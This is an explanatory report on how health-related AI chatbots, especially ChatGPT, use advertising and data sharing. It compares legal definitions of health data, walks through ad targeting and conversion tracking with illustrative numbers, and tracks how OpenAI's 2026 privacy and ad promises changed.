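# Advertising and data sharing in health-related AI products

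## How a health AI product can earn money from user profiles

Health-related AI products are chatbots, apps and professional tools that answer questions about physical or mental health or help people track it. Users tell these products about their symptoms, diagnoses, medicines and distress. This is all health data, which means any information that reveals something about an identifiable person's physical or mental health, whoever holds it. Some companies that collect health data earn money from advertising, and some share data about their users with other firms. Search engines and health apps did both before chatbots became popular. In November 2024, the campaign group Privacy International warned in *From chatbots to adbots* that chat logs can contain a lot of personal detail useful to advertisers, giving health questions as its example.

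Roughly a quarter to a third of American adults ask AI about health. A late 2025 survey by West Health and Gallup put the share at one in four, or more than 66 million people (West Health, 2026). KFF, in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had done so in the past year. Pew Research Center, in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), reported that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The pollsters asked different questions, so these figures can't be read as a clean trend. YouGov found that 8% of Americans turn to AI first for health advice, compared with 24% who start with a search engine and 22% who start with a professional.

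OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported in January 2026 that over 230 million people worldwide were asking the chatbot about health and wellness each week. By July, it put the number at more than 300 million in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). All of these are the company's own counts. It based the January figure on an analysis of de-identified conversations, so it can evidently sort conversations by topic on a very large scale.

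### The products and how they make money

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI take health questions, and some also have a health area. OpenAI opened one to American users in July 2026, and people can connect Apple Health or their hospital records to it. Such records are synced data, meaning records that a user connects to an AI product from another source. During early testing, more than 70% of the health conversations among people with access took place outside the health area, and OpenAI now lets users draw on connected records anywhere in ChatGPT. A privacy promise that covered only the health area would therefore leave out most of what people disclose.

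Wellness and therapy apps have narrower uses, such as counting calories, logging sleep or menstrual cycles, or offering exercises based on psychotherapy. Tools for doctors search the medical literature or draft notes after a visit, and their users are usually describing someone else.

A health AI product can make money in four main ways. Users, employers or hospitals may buy subscriptions. Advertisers may pay for space. Pharmacies, laboratories or clinics may pay a referral fee for each customer the product sends them. The company may also sell user data, for instance to a data broker, which collects and sells data about people it has no direct dealings with. A tool for doctors can earn a lot from advertising without knowing any patient's name, because drug makers will pay to reach prescribers who are looking up a condition their drugs treat.

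Many firms combine several sources of revenue. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, business products, developer fees and advertising. The company began testing ads in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The ads are shown to adults on the Free plan and on Go, a paid plan. OpenAI argues that ads help keep ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users, free. This argument has some force in health. KFF found that trouble affording or reaching care is one reason people, especially younger ones, ask AI about their health. A free product is worth most to people with this trouble, though adults who use the free plan are also shown ads.

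### From a typed symptom to a reported purchase

OpenAI's instructions to advertisers are detailed enough to show how one user's disclosure could move through an advertising system. ChatGPT's rules keep ads away from conversations about personal health, so the example below uses a hypothetical chatbot with a similar advertising system but no such rule.

A user might tell a chatbot that her fingers are stiff every morning and ask what could cause it. The chatbot answers, and software separately labels the conversation, perhaps as "joint pain" or "possible arthritis". A company that refuses to advertise beside health conversations also needs this step, because its software has to recognise those conversations to keep ads away from them.

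An ad chosen from the current conversation alone is contextual advertising. Help Net Security gives a harmless example in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Someone asks for help choosing a mattress and sees an ad beside the answer, selected based on the question and the person's rough location and device type. Contextual ads can also draw on more than the latest prompt. Privacy International described a Microsoft plan to match ads in its Copilot chatbot to the whole session.

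Personalised advertising uses a profile, a stored set of facts and guesses about a user that helps decide what they see. When personalisation is on, ChatGPT may use past chats, saved memories and the user's earlier interactions with ads, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. It also keeps a list of ad topics, which the user can view and delete. In the imagined case, the profile now contains "arthritis", although nobody diagnosed it and the user never typed the word. This is inferred health data, a conclusion about someone's health drawn from other facts. Three weeks later, she asks for gift ideas or a recipe and sees an ad for a joint supplement. A rule that keeps ads out of health conversations would not stop this ad, because it appears in a conversation that isn't about health.

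OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, explains how advertisers set their terms in advance. They write "context hints" describing conversations where their product may be relevant, and set a maximum bid per click or per thousand showings. The hints guide matching but don't guarantee it. During a user's conversation, an automatic auction compares the eligible bids, and the winning ad appears under the answer with a label.

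An advertiser can also upload its own list of people to target. OpenAI accepts lists of email addresses or phone numbers, either plain or hashed (*Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*). A hash function turns an address into a fixed string of characters. The same address always gives the same string, and nobody can simply run the function backwards to recover the address. But the platform can hash its own users' addresses and look for identical strings to find which users are on the list. X calls its version a "blind match". Hashing hides an address from a stranger who intercepts the file, but it does very little to hide a user from a platform where she has an account.

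OpenAI lets an advertiser aim ads at an uploaded list of people only if at least 25,000 of them match its users, and it does not show the advertiser who matched. The advertiser can also raise its bid for people on the list by up to ten times. If a seller of glucose monitors uploaded a list of its customers, the fact that someone was on the list would itself be health data.

If the user clicks the supplement ad, the advertiser wants to know whether she then buys. To find out, it uses a tracker, which is code in a website or app that reports users' actions to another company. A common kind is the pixel, a few lines of script on the advertiser's pages. According to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*, the link in a ChatGPT ad carries a click reference, which OpenAI's pixel stores in a cookie on the advertiser's site. When she pays, the pixel reports the order and its value along with the reference,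 which links the sale to the ad. These reports are called conversion data.

The events that advertisers report to OpenAI can be quite specific. OpenAI's *JavaScript Pixel*, a manual for web developers, lists completed orders and scheduled appointments among the standard events, and an order can include product names. The pixel treats consent as given unless the website specifies otherwise or the pixel finds a stored refusal. OpenAI's *Conversions API* describes a second route, in which the advertiser's server sends data directly to OpenAI's. This data can include a hashed email address, an IP address and a postcode, and can cover sales made by phone or in a shop.

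The link may remain even without the click reference. OpenAI's web pixel has a feature that detects supported customer details people type into forms on the advertiser's site, hashes them in the browser and sends the hashes along. OpenAI switched this feature on by default for new pixels and scheduled the same change for existing ones in August 2026, but advertisers can turn it off.

Advertisers can mark a reported event to keep it out of what OpenAI calls "future user-level personalization", but events are unmarked by default. This suggests that a reported purchase may also help choose that person's later ads. In the imagined case, a guess about stiff fingers has been followed by a recorded purchase of a joint supplement, which is better evidence of arthritis than the original question was.

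### What an inferred illness is worth at auction

The numbers in this example are invented. An advertiser bids $4 per click, which is within the $3 to $5 that OpenAI suggests as a starting point. Assume for now that it pays its full bid. What the platform earns from a thousand showings is then

1,000 × click rate × price per click.

At $4 per click, if the system knows nothing useful about the viewers and predicts that 0.5% will click, a thousand showings should bring five clicks and $20. If it has inferred that the viewers have an illness the product is meant for, and predicts that 2% will click, a thousand showings should bring 20 clicks and $80. The ad and the bid are the same in both cases, so the extra $60 comes from the platform's knowledge of its users' health. The platform earns it without sharing any information about them outside the company.

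Conversion data can then also raise the price per click. If the reports show that clicks from an ad group aimed at arthritis lead to a sale twice as often as other clicks, the advertiser can double its bid to $8 and still spend the same on each sale. The thousand showings are now worth up to $160.

Real auctions return less than this. OpenAI uses a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. Its guide does not give the formula, but in the textbook version the system multiplies each bid by the predicted click rate, the highest product wins, and the winner pays only enough per click to match the runner-up's product. What the platform earns therefore depends on the runner-up. Here are three invented auctions in which the winner bids $4 and the runner-up bids $3:

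| What the system has inferred | Winner's click rate | Runner-up's click rate | Price per click | Earned per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about health | 0.5% | 0.5% | $3.00 | $15 |
| An illness relevant to both ads | 2% | 2% | $3.00 | $60 |
| An illness relevant to the winner only | 2% | 0.5% | $0.75 | $15 |

In the last row, the platform gains nothing from its inference, and the advertiser gets 20 clicks for the price of five. Such bargains tend to attract competitors, and once a second advertiser wants the same patients, the middle row applies. Health inferences should therefore earn the most for conditions with several rival sellers, with weight loss a likely example, and little for rare diseases with a single treatment.

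The size of the effect in practice is much less clear. OpenAI's guides don't include click rates by topic, so the jump from 0.5% to 2% is an assumption. OpenAI also says in its US privacy policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. The dollar amounts are at least realistic. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, reports that the default maximum bid for a thousand showings in ChatGPT is $60, which is what a $4 bid per click would bring in at a click rate of 1.5%.

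A platform might prefer not to sell health data at all. Once a buyer has a list of people with arthritis, it can use the list without the platform and perhaps resell it. If the platform instead keeps its inference that someone has arthritis to itself, it can use that inference to auction ad space each time the person comes back.

### Using, disclosing and selling

Most discussions of this subject confuse internal use, disclosure and sale. Internal use means the company itself uses the data, as the platform does in the auction above. Disclosure means passing data to another party, and sale means doing so for money or other value. A company's promise not to sell data does not rule out using it internally or disclosing it without getting anything of value in return.

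OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) states, "We don't 'sell' Personal Data." It lists personalising ads for Free and Go users, which is internal use, as one of the purposes for which OpenAI uses personal data. It also states that OpenAI may receive information from advertisers about users' purchases, and that it discloses data to service providers, to what it calls marketing partners, and to a successor company in a merger or bankruptcy.

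OpenAI uses marketing partners to promote its own products. It explains on a help page that it gives social networks and large advertising platforms cookie identifiers, IP addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers, along with facts such as whether someone signed up for the free plan. The partners match this data to their own users and show those users ads for products such as a paid ChatGPT plan. The data does not include conversations or uploaded files. This practice is consistent with the statement about selling, but some American state laws class it as targeted advertising and give users a right to opt out.

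OpenAI also doesn't give advertisers the conversations beside which their ads appear, only totals such as views and clicks. An advertiser can still learn about a person from a click. It can write an ad group around one condition and tag that group's link, since OpenAI allows fixed tracking labels in web addresses. Anyone who arrives through that link probably had a conversation or a profile that fitted the condition. If the visitor then orders something under her own name, the advertiser can connect a named person to a likely illness. The guess may be wrong because the targeting hints are loose, and ChatGPT's ban on ads in personal health conversations should make such cases rarer there. On a platform without that ban, the advertiser could build a list of probable patients even though the platform never sold or sent it one.

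## When a conversation counts as health data

A company that promises to keep health data out of its advertising has to decide which conversations contain health data. Laws differ on this, so the same chatbot message can count as health data under European law but fall outside America's main health privacy law.

### Three legal definitions

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, defines health information partly by who holds it. According to *HIPAA Regulations*, the law firm Bricker Graydon's copy of the rules, the information must relate to someone's health, care or payment for care, and be "created or received by" a health care provider, a health plan, an employer or a clearinghouse, which is a firm that processes billing data. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists whom the rules bind: health plans, clearinghouses, providers who send health information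 electronically for certain transactions and, under some provisions, their contractors. That list does not include employers, although the definition does.

HIPAA doesn't normally apply to a company that runs a chatbot for the public. If a woman describes a lump to her hospital's own chatbot, HIPAA covers her words, but not if she types them into a general chatbot.

The Washington State Legislature passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to cover health data that HIPAA misses. *RCW 19.373.010* defines "consumer health data" by its content, as personal information that "identifies the consumer's past, present, or future physical or mental health status". The Act's examples include symptoms, diagnoses, medication and data that identifies someone seeking health care services. If a company links a person to a condition using facts "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including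 by machine learning, the result is also consumer health data.

According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's guidance, *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy*, a record that someone bought deodorant is ordinarily not health data, but an app that tracks how much someone sweats is collecting health data. Ordinary facts become health data only when a company processes them to connect a person with a health status.

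The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the broadest test. It defines data concerning health as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health that reveals "information about his or her health status". Companies may not process health data, which is a type of special category data, unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. The definition's scope depends on the word "reveal", which three court rulings have interpreted very broadly.

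### How European judges widened the definition

In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law (C-184/20). The law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* explains that the case began with a sanction against someone who had filed no declaration. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can disclose a person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such names counted as processing special category data, because a reader could work out the sensitive fact by "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

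The same reasoning applies to health data. The GDPR restricts data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, but data "concerning" health. The judges rejected the reading that "concerning" covers only openly medical data, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data contains the word "reveal".

The next case was about advertising. In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided that Facebook was abusing its dominant position by combining data from different platforms to target ads (Fortune, 2023). Facebook challenged the decision, and a German court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. One was about sensitive websites that send Facebook data about their visitors through cookies and similar trackers. *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives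 health-related websites, gay dating sites and political party sites as examples.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the CJEU (2023) held that a social network processes special category data when it collects visits to health-related pages, links them to a user's account and uses them, if doing so can reveal something sensitive about the user or anybody else. The court added that people do not make such data public merely by visiting a site. It was less clear about which visits are revealing enough, and *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2*, by the legal scholar Barczentewicz, complains that it "didn't provide much guidance" on this. Booking an appointment on an HIV clinic's site, for example, reveals much more about a person than reading a newspaper's health pages.

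The broadest ruling is the CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024). A German pharmacist had been selling medicines on Amazon since 2017, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024). By law only pharmacies could sell these medicines, but customers didn't need a prescription. A rival pharmacist sued under unfair competition law, arguing that the orders contained health data and that the seller had not obtained explicit consent. The German judges had a reasonable doubt about whether the orders contained health data, because someone who orders a medicine without a prescription may be buying it for a relative or a neighbour, and the order may then show nothing about the buyer's health.

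The CJEU ruled in *Lindenapotheke* that a customer's name, address and order details are health data when the customer orders medicine. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* reports that the court ruled against the opinion of its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule. An order links a person to a medicine, and therefore to the conditions it treats. The details count as the customer's health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. If it is for someone else who can be identified from the order, that person's health data is involved instead. The ruling applies even if the inference about someone's health is wrong or the seller isn't trying to learn about anyone's health.

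So if a chatbot company stores a guess that a user has arthritis, that guess is health data in Europe even if it is wrong. The company may still process it if an exception applies, and the later section on European law covers the duties that follow.

Washington State would treat the pharmacy order differently from Europe, where it is health data regardless of what the pharmacy does with it. The state's Attorney General counts a purchase of non-prescription medicine as consumer health data only if the company infers something about the buyer's health from it.

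### Five hard cases

The table below applies each definition as written to things a logged-in adult might share with a general chatbot run by a company that is neither a health provider nor a provider's contractor. It leaves aside where the user lives, and a court could disagree with several of the entries.

| What the user brings | HIPAA | Washington | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about a parent's dementia | No | Probably | Yes, if the parent is identifiable |
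| A search for fragrance-free lotion | No | Only if the company infers a condition | Unclear |
| A request for a short story about depression | No | Only if the company links it to the user's health | Unclear |
| A recipe request that mentions the user's insulin | No | Yes | Yes |
| A laboratory result synced from a hospital | Only the hospital's copy | Yes | Yes |

A question about a parent's dementia may count as health data even though the person typing isn't ill. Washington's law covers data that identifies a consumer seeking health care services, including any service to "learn about a person's mental or physical health". A chatbot that explains the later stages of dementia arguably provides one. European law is simpler to apply because the question can be data about the parent's own health. The CJEU mentioned customers who refer to a family member in an order, and the words "my mother",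 in an account under the user's real name, usually identify one woman.

A user who searches for fragrance-free lotion may have eczema, an allergy or a new pregnancy, or may just dislike perfume. One example in Washington's guidance is a retailer that, according to media reports in 2012, gave shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on what they bought. Under the guidance, the score is consumer health data, though the purchases ordinarily are not. The lotion search would likewise become consumer health data when software scored it. In Europe, the CJEU set no minimum probability for linking a purchase to a health condition. A lotion has no official list of illnesses it treats, so the link is weaker than for a medicine. But if any deducible hint were enough, much ordinary shopping would be special category data, and shops would need explicit consent or another exception to handle it. The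 judges seem unlikely to have wanted this, but the ruling doesn't clearly exclude it.

When a user asks for a story about depression, the invented character has no health data, and the user could be a novelist, a student with homework or someone who finds it easier to describe their own life as fiction. The risk arises if the company's software labels the conversation "depression" and adds the label to the user's profile. That associates a real person with an illness, and under European law it is no defence that the guess was wrong. A keyword filter would also do badly here, because it would flag the novelist and miss someone who asks for a story about a man who can't get out of bed.

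A lawyer can easily classify a recipe conversation that mentions insulin as health data. Washington's list includes the use of prescribed medication, and under *Lindenapotheke* a link between a medicine and its user is enough. Classifying it is harder for software, because almost everything in the conversation is about cooking. A system that gives each conversation one topic will probably label this one as food, and the label won't reflect the one word that discloses diabetes.

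When a patient connects her hospital records to a chatbot, HIPAA covers the hospital's copy of a laboratory result but normally not the chatbot company's. The US health department explained, in comments reprinted in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*, that many organisations may use identifiable health information, but that it has jurisdiction only over health plans, clearinghouses and certain providers. OpenAI accepts in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) that some information people provide to its health feature may be consumer health data under Washington State law.

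OpenAI also promises in the notice not to target ads using synced data. This promise is fairly easy to keep, since the company knows which records came through a connected account and doesn't have to interpret them. It gets harder once the user starts talking about those records. If memory is on, conversations that use connected records can create memories, which ChatGPT may use to personalise ads. OpenAI doesn't train its foundation models on synced data, but it may use conversations that refer to that data, and content derived from it, for training, depending on the user's settings. For advertising, the notice mentions only the synced data, so it is unclear whether the promise covers a memory such as "has high cholesterol", though OpenAI's separate filter for sensitive conversations may keep such a memory away from ads.

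### What software can infer about people

These cases matter more because research from before the chatbot era suggests that software can guess personal traits fairly well. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that predicted such traits from Facebook likes, search logs, the language of social media posts and public Spotify playlists. Most of those methods needed large labelled datasets and specially trained software, but a general language model needs neither. Chen and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer personal attributes from people's online posts, for a fraction of the money and time that human analysts need.

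Chen and colleagues tested whether a model could do this using only the ads Facebook had shown a person, without seeing anything the person had written. Their data came from the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project whose volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads in their feeds between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers also filled in a questionnaire about themselves, so the researchers could check the model's guesses. After filtering, the dataset covered 891 people and 435,314 ad showings.

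Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, first turned each ad into a short description with categories and brand names. For each browsing session of 3 to 50 ads, it then used the descriptions to predict six traits of the viewer and listed its reasons. Finally, it combined its notes from all of a person's sessions into an overall prediction. The researchers gave it no training for the task.

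The table below shows how often the overall guess was right when the model also had some background on Australia. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common answer among these volunteers, calculated from the sample's make-up.

| Trait | Model correct | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76% | 64% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% |
| Education | 44% | 42% |
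| Party preference | 42% | 37% |
| Age bracket | 41% | 21% |
| Income bracket | 9% | 16% |

Chen and colleagues call the model's accuracy alarming, which is too strong for most of these traits. The model did best on age, where it was twice as accurate as a simple guess and its average error was less than one age bracket. It did only slightly better than the guess on education and political party, and worse on income.

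The paper reports larger gains because its baselines come from the Australian population, which the volunteers did not resemble. For example, the baseline that always names the country's most common party scored 3%, because only 28 of the 891 people preferred the Liberal–National Coalition. However, a real snoop wouldn't know the group's make-up either, and always giving the same answer never identifies the people who differ from the majority.

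The researchers also asked six annotators to guess the same traits from the ads in 100 sessions. The annotators got gender right 74% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5, the best model on that trait. They got employment right 38% of the time, compared with 53% for the best model. The comparison is imperfect because the annotators saw pictures and the models read descriptions. The automated method cost 223 times less than the human one and was 52 times faster, so one person could use it on a very large number of targets.

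The participants were volunteers who lived in one country and used Facebook on a desktop computer, so the percentages may not apply to other groups. More importantly, Chen and colleagues did not test any health trait, so their results do not show how well a model would detect diabetes or depression. Ads for glucose monitors might make diabetes easier to guess than voting habits, but this is conjecture.

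Their study suggests a way for health data to leak from a chatbot that personalises ads. The researchers considered a browser extension, such as a coupon finder, that has permission to read web pages and secretly collects the ads on them. If a chatbot used a health profile to choose ads, the extension's operator could infer something about the profile from those ads without reading a conversation. An extension that could read the conversation would usually reveal more, because people tell chatbots their symptoms directly.

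### Whether a promise can rest on the line

A filter for health conversations will miss some of them and wrongly flag some other conversations, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Suppose that 50,000 of a million messages are about health, which is close to the share OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. Suppose also, using rates invented for illustration, that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then misses 2,500 health messages and keeps ads away from 19,000 other messages. The company can make the filter more cautious so that it misses fewer health messages, but it will then lose more advertising space. The number of missed health messages therefore depends partly on a commercial decision, and users cannot check that number from outside.

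Better software would reduce both kinds of mistake, and a strong language model should usually classify the insulin recipe correctly if the company pays to run one on every message. It can't reliably classify the story about depression, because the text may not contain the answer. A filter that checks each conversation separately will also miss what several reveal together. Requests for fragrance-free lotion, food that settles nausea and a list of names are unremarkable in separate conversations, but together they suggest a pregnancy. In the Lithuanian case, the CJEU similarly warned that combining published details could build up "a particularly detailed picture" of someone's private life.

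A company could instead promise not to infer anyone's health, much as OpenAI does in its US privacy policy. One advantage is that the company controls its own labels and an auditor could inspect them. But an advertising system can sort people by health without labeling them. If users who make those three requests often click on ads for prenatal vitamins, the system will learn to show them more such ads, even if the word "pregnant" appears nowhere in its records.

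Something like this has happened with other traits. In 2022, Meta removed advertisers' option to target people by interest in health causes and by several other sensitive categories. Yet Chen and colleagues cite several audits which found that ad delivery still followed private attributes even when the advertiser chose neutral settings. Under the European test, such a system could be processing health data whether or not anyone intended it. In Washington, the answer would depend on whether an unlabelled prediction "associates" a person with a condition.

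A company can therefore realistically make an absolute promise about records that arrive from a hospital or a health app, as long as the promise also covers whatever the chatbot derives from them. For conversations plainly about health, it can promise a good filter with a known error rate. It can't guarantee that a user's health will never affect which ads they see if its advertising system learns from their past conversations and clicks.

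## Rules on health conversations and advertising in ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google

OpenAI's rules on health and advertising are in several documents, most of which it revised in 2026. The rules cover which conversations may carry ads, which businesses may buy them, what information OpenAI may use to choose them, and what information OpenAI and advertisers exchange. Readers can easily confuse a promise about one of these with a promise about another. For example, if OpenAI keeps ads out of a conversation about someone's illness, it might still use that conversation to choose an ad the following week.

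### Which ChatGPT conversations may carry an ad

When OpenAI announced its ad test on 9 February 2026, its initial placement rule, which decides where ads may appear, kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Taken literally, this covered every conversation about health, including a question about sunscreen. OpenAI also said it would expand as its safeguards matured.

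OpenAI relaxed its ad placement rules within three months. The changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026) records that in April, medical, legal and financial advice stopped being "categorically blocked from ads by default", while ads remained barred from sensitive conversations. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* that the company had made its placement policy more precise for regulated categories. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026), the February announcement still had its original, stricter wording in August, although OpenAI had updated that page three times.

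The policy of 20 November 2026 bars ads in conversations that involve a "sensitive health condition" of the user, a family member or a close friend, or significant mental health distress in a specific person. It also bars ads in conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, a serious health condition or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Suicidal crises are on a separate list of topics that advertisers wouldn't want their brands to appear next to.

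Under OpenAI's safeguards, whether a conversation can carry ads depends on the subject, whether it is central to the discussion, and whether someone discloses a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily rule out ads, so a recipe request that mentions the user's insulin can probably carry one because the conversation is about cooking. Educational or fictional framing doesn't automatically make a conversation eligible for ads, so a request for a story about depression may still be excluded.

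That recipe request is health data under both Washington's law and the GDPR, so OpenAI's placement rule permits ads beside some conversations that contain health data. This is consistent with the stated aim of avoiding ads that feel intrusive or inappropriate, since few people would object to an ad for a saucepan.

The policy doesn't define "sensitive". HIV and cancer surely qualify and a mild cold probably doesn't, but arthritis, acne and high blood pressure might or might not. Questions that don't mention the user's own health may be a bigger gap. Someone who asks how the diabetes drug metformin works, without saying she takes it, has disclosed no condition, and since April a question's medical topic no longer blocks ads by default. Presumably many people ask about their own illnesses this way, as they would with a search engine.

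OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the rule will always work. Its contract with advertisers, the *Advertising Terms* (2026), commits it only to "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep ads away from content that violates its advertising policies. If an ad appears in the wrong place, the advertiser may receive a credit, but the contract gives users no remedy. Users can report an ad inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it may pause the ad while it investigates a serious case.

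### Which health businesses may buy ads

OpenAI has also loosened its rules on who can advertise. According to Marketing Brew, in spring 2026 the company added a statement to its policy page that it may approve healthcare advertisers manually, case by case. In July, OpenAI specified which kinds of health business could apply and in which markets.

Under the November policy, approved advertisers in the United States may promote:

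- hospitals and urgent care
- dental services
- vision services and products
- health insurance
- medical tests and diagnostic products
- dietary supplements
- consumer medical devices, wearables and apps
- minimally invasive cosmetic procedures
- disease awareness campaigns that don't argue for a policy

OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare ads outside the United States. In all countries, it refuses ads for experimental therapies, invasive or high-risk procedures, unapproved medical products, and health products that exploit distress or body image concerns. The healthcare ads it may approve in the United States include disease awareness campaigns but not ads for prescription medicines. Drug makers often pay for campaigns that describe a disease without naming the medicine they sell for it, and they could run these in ChatGPT if OpenAI approves them.

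General wellness products that make no medical claims, such as fitness equipment and menstrual products, don't need this approval, and neither do supplements widely sold through major retailers. The policy bars diet pills, detox programmes and health coaching. The joint supplement in the earlier example could therefore be advertised either by an approved health advertiser or as an ordinary shop product, if the ad makes no claim about arthritis.

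An approved hospital still can't place its ad beside a user's account of their own heart failure, but the ad may appear beside a general medical question or in a conversation unrelated to health. Health advertisers are likely to be most interested in conversations that fall just outside what OpenAI treats as "sensitive", such as a question about what a hearing test costs. An ad there might well be useful to the person asking, but OpenAI also earns more if it defines "sensitive" more narrowly.

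### What ChatGPT may draw on when it picks an ad

How ad personalisation starts may differ by country. In February, OpenAI said it would match ads to past chats during the American test. In August, Help Net Security described a notice in which OpenAI promises to ask users to opt in before it personalises ads, but did not name the countries. OpenAI initially withheld personalised ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, where the law is stricter.

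The placement rule governs only where an ad appears. It wouldn't stop a health conversation from shaping a later ad elsewhere, as in the joint supplement example. That depends on whether OpenAI lets health memories reach its advertising system.

OpenAI's help page on ads has a section about which user signals can be used to show ads and which are not used. It lists the signals that may be used, including past chats and memory, and then what advertisers never receive, including sensitive information such as health. It doesn't name any kind of user information that OpenAI itself keeps out of ad selection.

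OpenAI may well filter out health memories. It describes the information used for personalisation as "select signals", its February announcement mentioned guardrails against narrow targeting, and its US privacy policy includes a statement about not inferring characteristics from sensitive data. It has also built software to recognise sensitive conversations, which it could easily apply to memories. But OpenAI does not state in its ad policies or on its help page that it filters out health memories, and users have no direct way to check.

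### What advertisers receive and what they send back

OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, but they could still use tagged links to build lists of probable patients, as described earlier. OpenAI's terms prohibit this by barring advertisers from combining reporting data in a way that identifies a person, and from using data they collect through the service to build profiles or audience segments relating to OpenAI's users. However, the ban's effectiveness depends on enforcement, because the list would be stored on the advertiser's own computers.

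According to PPC Land, OpenAI's US privacy policy of 30 April 2026 was the first to state explicitly that the company also receives purchase data from advertisers. OpenAI was then aiming for $2.4 billion in advertising revenue in 2026, and advertisers are more willing to spend when they can see which ads lead to sales.

OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November, forbid advertisers from sending health data. The ban covers consumer health data as Washington state law defines it, and any other data that could identify someone's past, present or future health. Customer lists that advertisers upload must come from their own dealings with people, not from data brokers. An August addendum from OpenAI also forbids event or audience names that reveal or imply such information. A glucose monitor seller therefore may not upload its customer list, even under a neutral name.

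These rules are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to admit hospitals, dentists and testing companies as advertisers. If a clinic that tests for sexually transmitted infections reports a booking along with the patient's hashed email address, the report is probably health data, even if the event has a generic name. On a plain reading, the rules bar such a clinic from reporting bookings by identifiable people. OpenAI leaves the advertiser to work this out and requires it to vouch that it has complied. The advertiser also has to switch off the pixel's automatic collection of contact details.

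OpenAI says it does not currently use data sent through its Conversions API, the server-to-server route, for user-level personalisation. A purchase reported that way should not, for now, help choose the same person's next ad. The company has left open the option of changing this, and says it would then respect any opt-out the advertiser had attached. Some advertisers can see how many people bought something within a day of seeing an ad, so the matching can include people who never clicked.

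### How the promises about the health area changed

OpenAI made its strongest promise in January 2026, when it introduced ChatGPT Health as a separate space with its own memories. The company said in its announcement that health information and memories would "never flow back into your non-Health chats". The early help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, stated that OpenAI did not use health conversations, memories or files for ads and showed no ads in the space. The promise covered both data from hospitals and data that users typed themselves, so users didn't have to tell the two apart.

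The January promise covered only health conversations held inside the space. OpenAI reported in July that over 70% of health conversations among a limited group of early testers took place outside it, though the share might differ among other users. For people without access, the promise covered no health conversations. All conversations outside the space fell under the ordinary rules on ad placement and personalisation.

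OpenAI treated the figure as evidence of a design problem. It reasoned that people mention a food allergy while planning dinner, and that having to move to a separate space added an unnecessary step. From July, users could let ChatGPT draw on their synced data in any conversation. This was probably more convenient, but it removed the separation that had made the original promise easy to understand and fairly easy to keep. Early testers' old chats remained in a separate project whose memories stay inside it.

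In its July announcement, OpenAI replaced its earlier promise with a narrower one. It said it would not use connected records, or conversations that use them, to train its foundation models or target ads. ChatGPT could now create memories from health conversations and use them in other chats, though OpenAI said it did not create memories directly from the synced records. The newer help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, repeated both points in early November.

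ChatGPT also now asks for permission less often. In July, it asked by default before using connected records in a reply. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which allows "low-risk actions" by default. This appears to let ChatGPT read the records without asking each time, so a user may not always notice that a conversation has used them.

OpenAI narrowed its promise again in the privacy notice of 19 November. It now promises not to target ads using "data synced via Connected Health Accounts", but no longer mentions conversations that use the data.

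| Date | What OpenAI said it would not use to target ads | Where memories from health conversations could be used |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 and early help page | All conversations, memories and files in the health area | Only in the health area |
| July to early November 2026 | Synced data and conversations that use it | Other chats too |
| 19 November 2026 | Synced data | Other chats too |

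The November notice openly reverses the July promise about training on conversations that use synced data, but it doesn't mention advertising in connection with those conversations. The July promise covered training and advertising in a single sentence, so the change to the advertising part may be a side effect of rewriting the training part, or it may be deliberate.

OpenAI's notice therefore leaves open whether a conversation that used synced data, or a memory created in one, can inform later ads as other past chats can. This omission is not evidence that OpenAI uses either for advertising.

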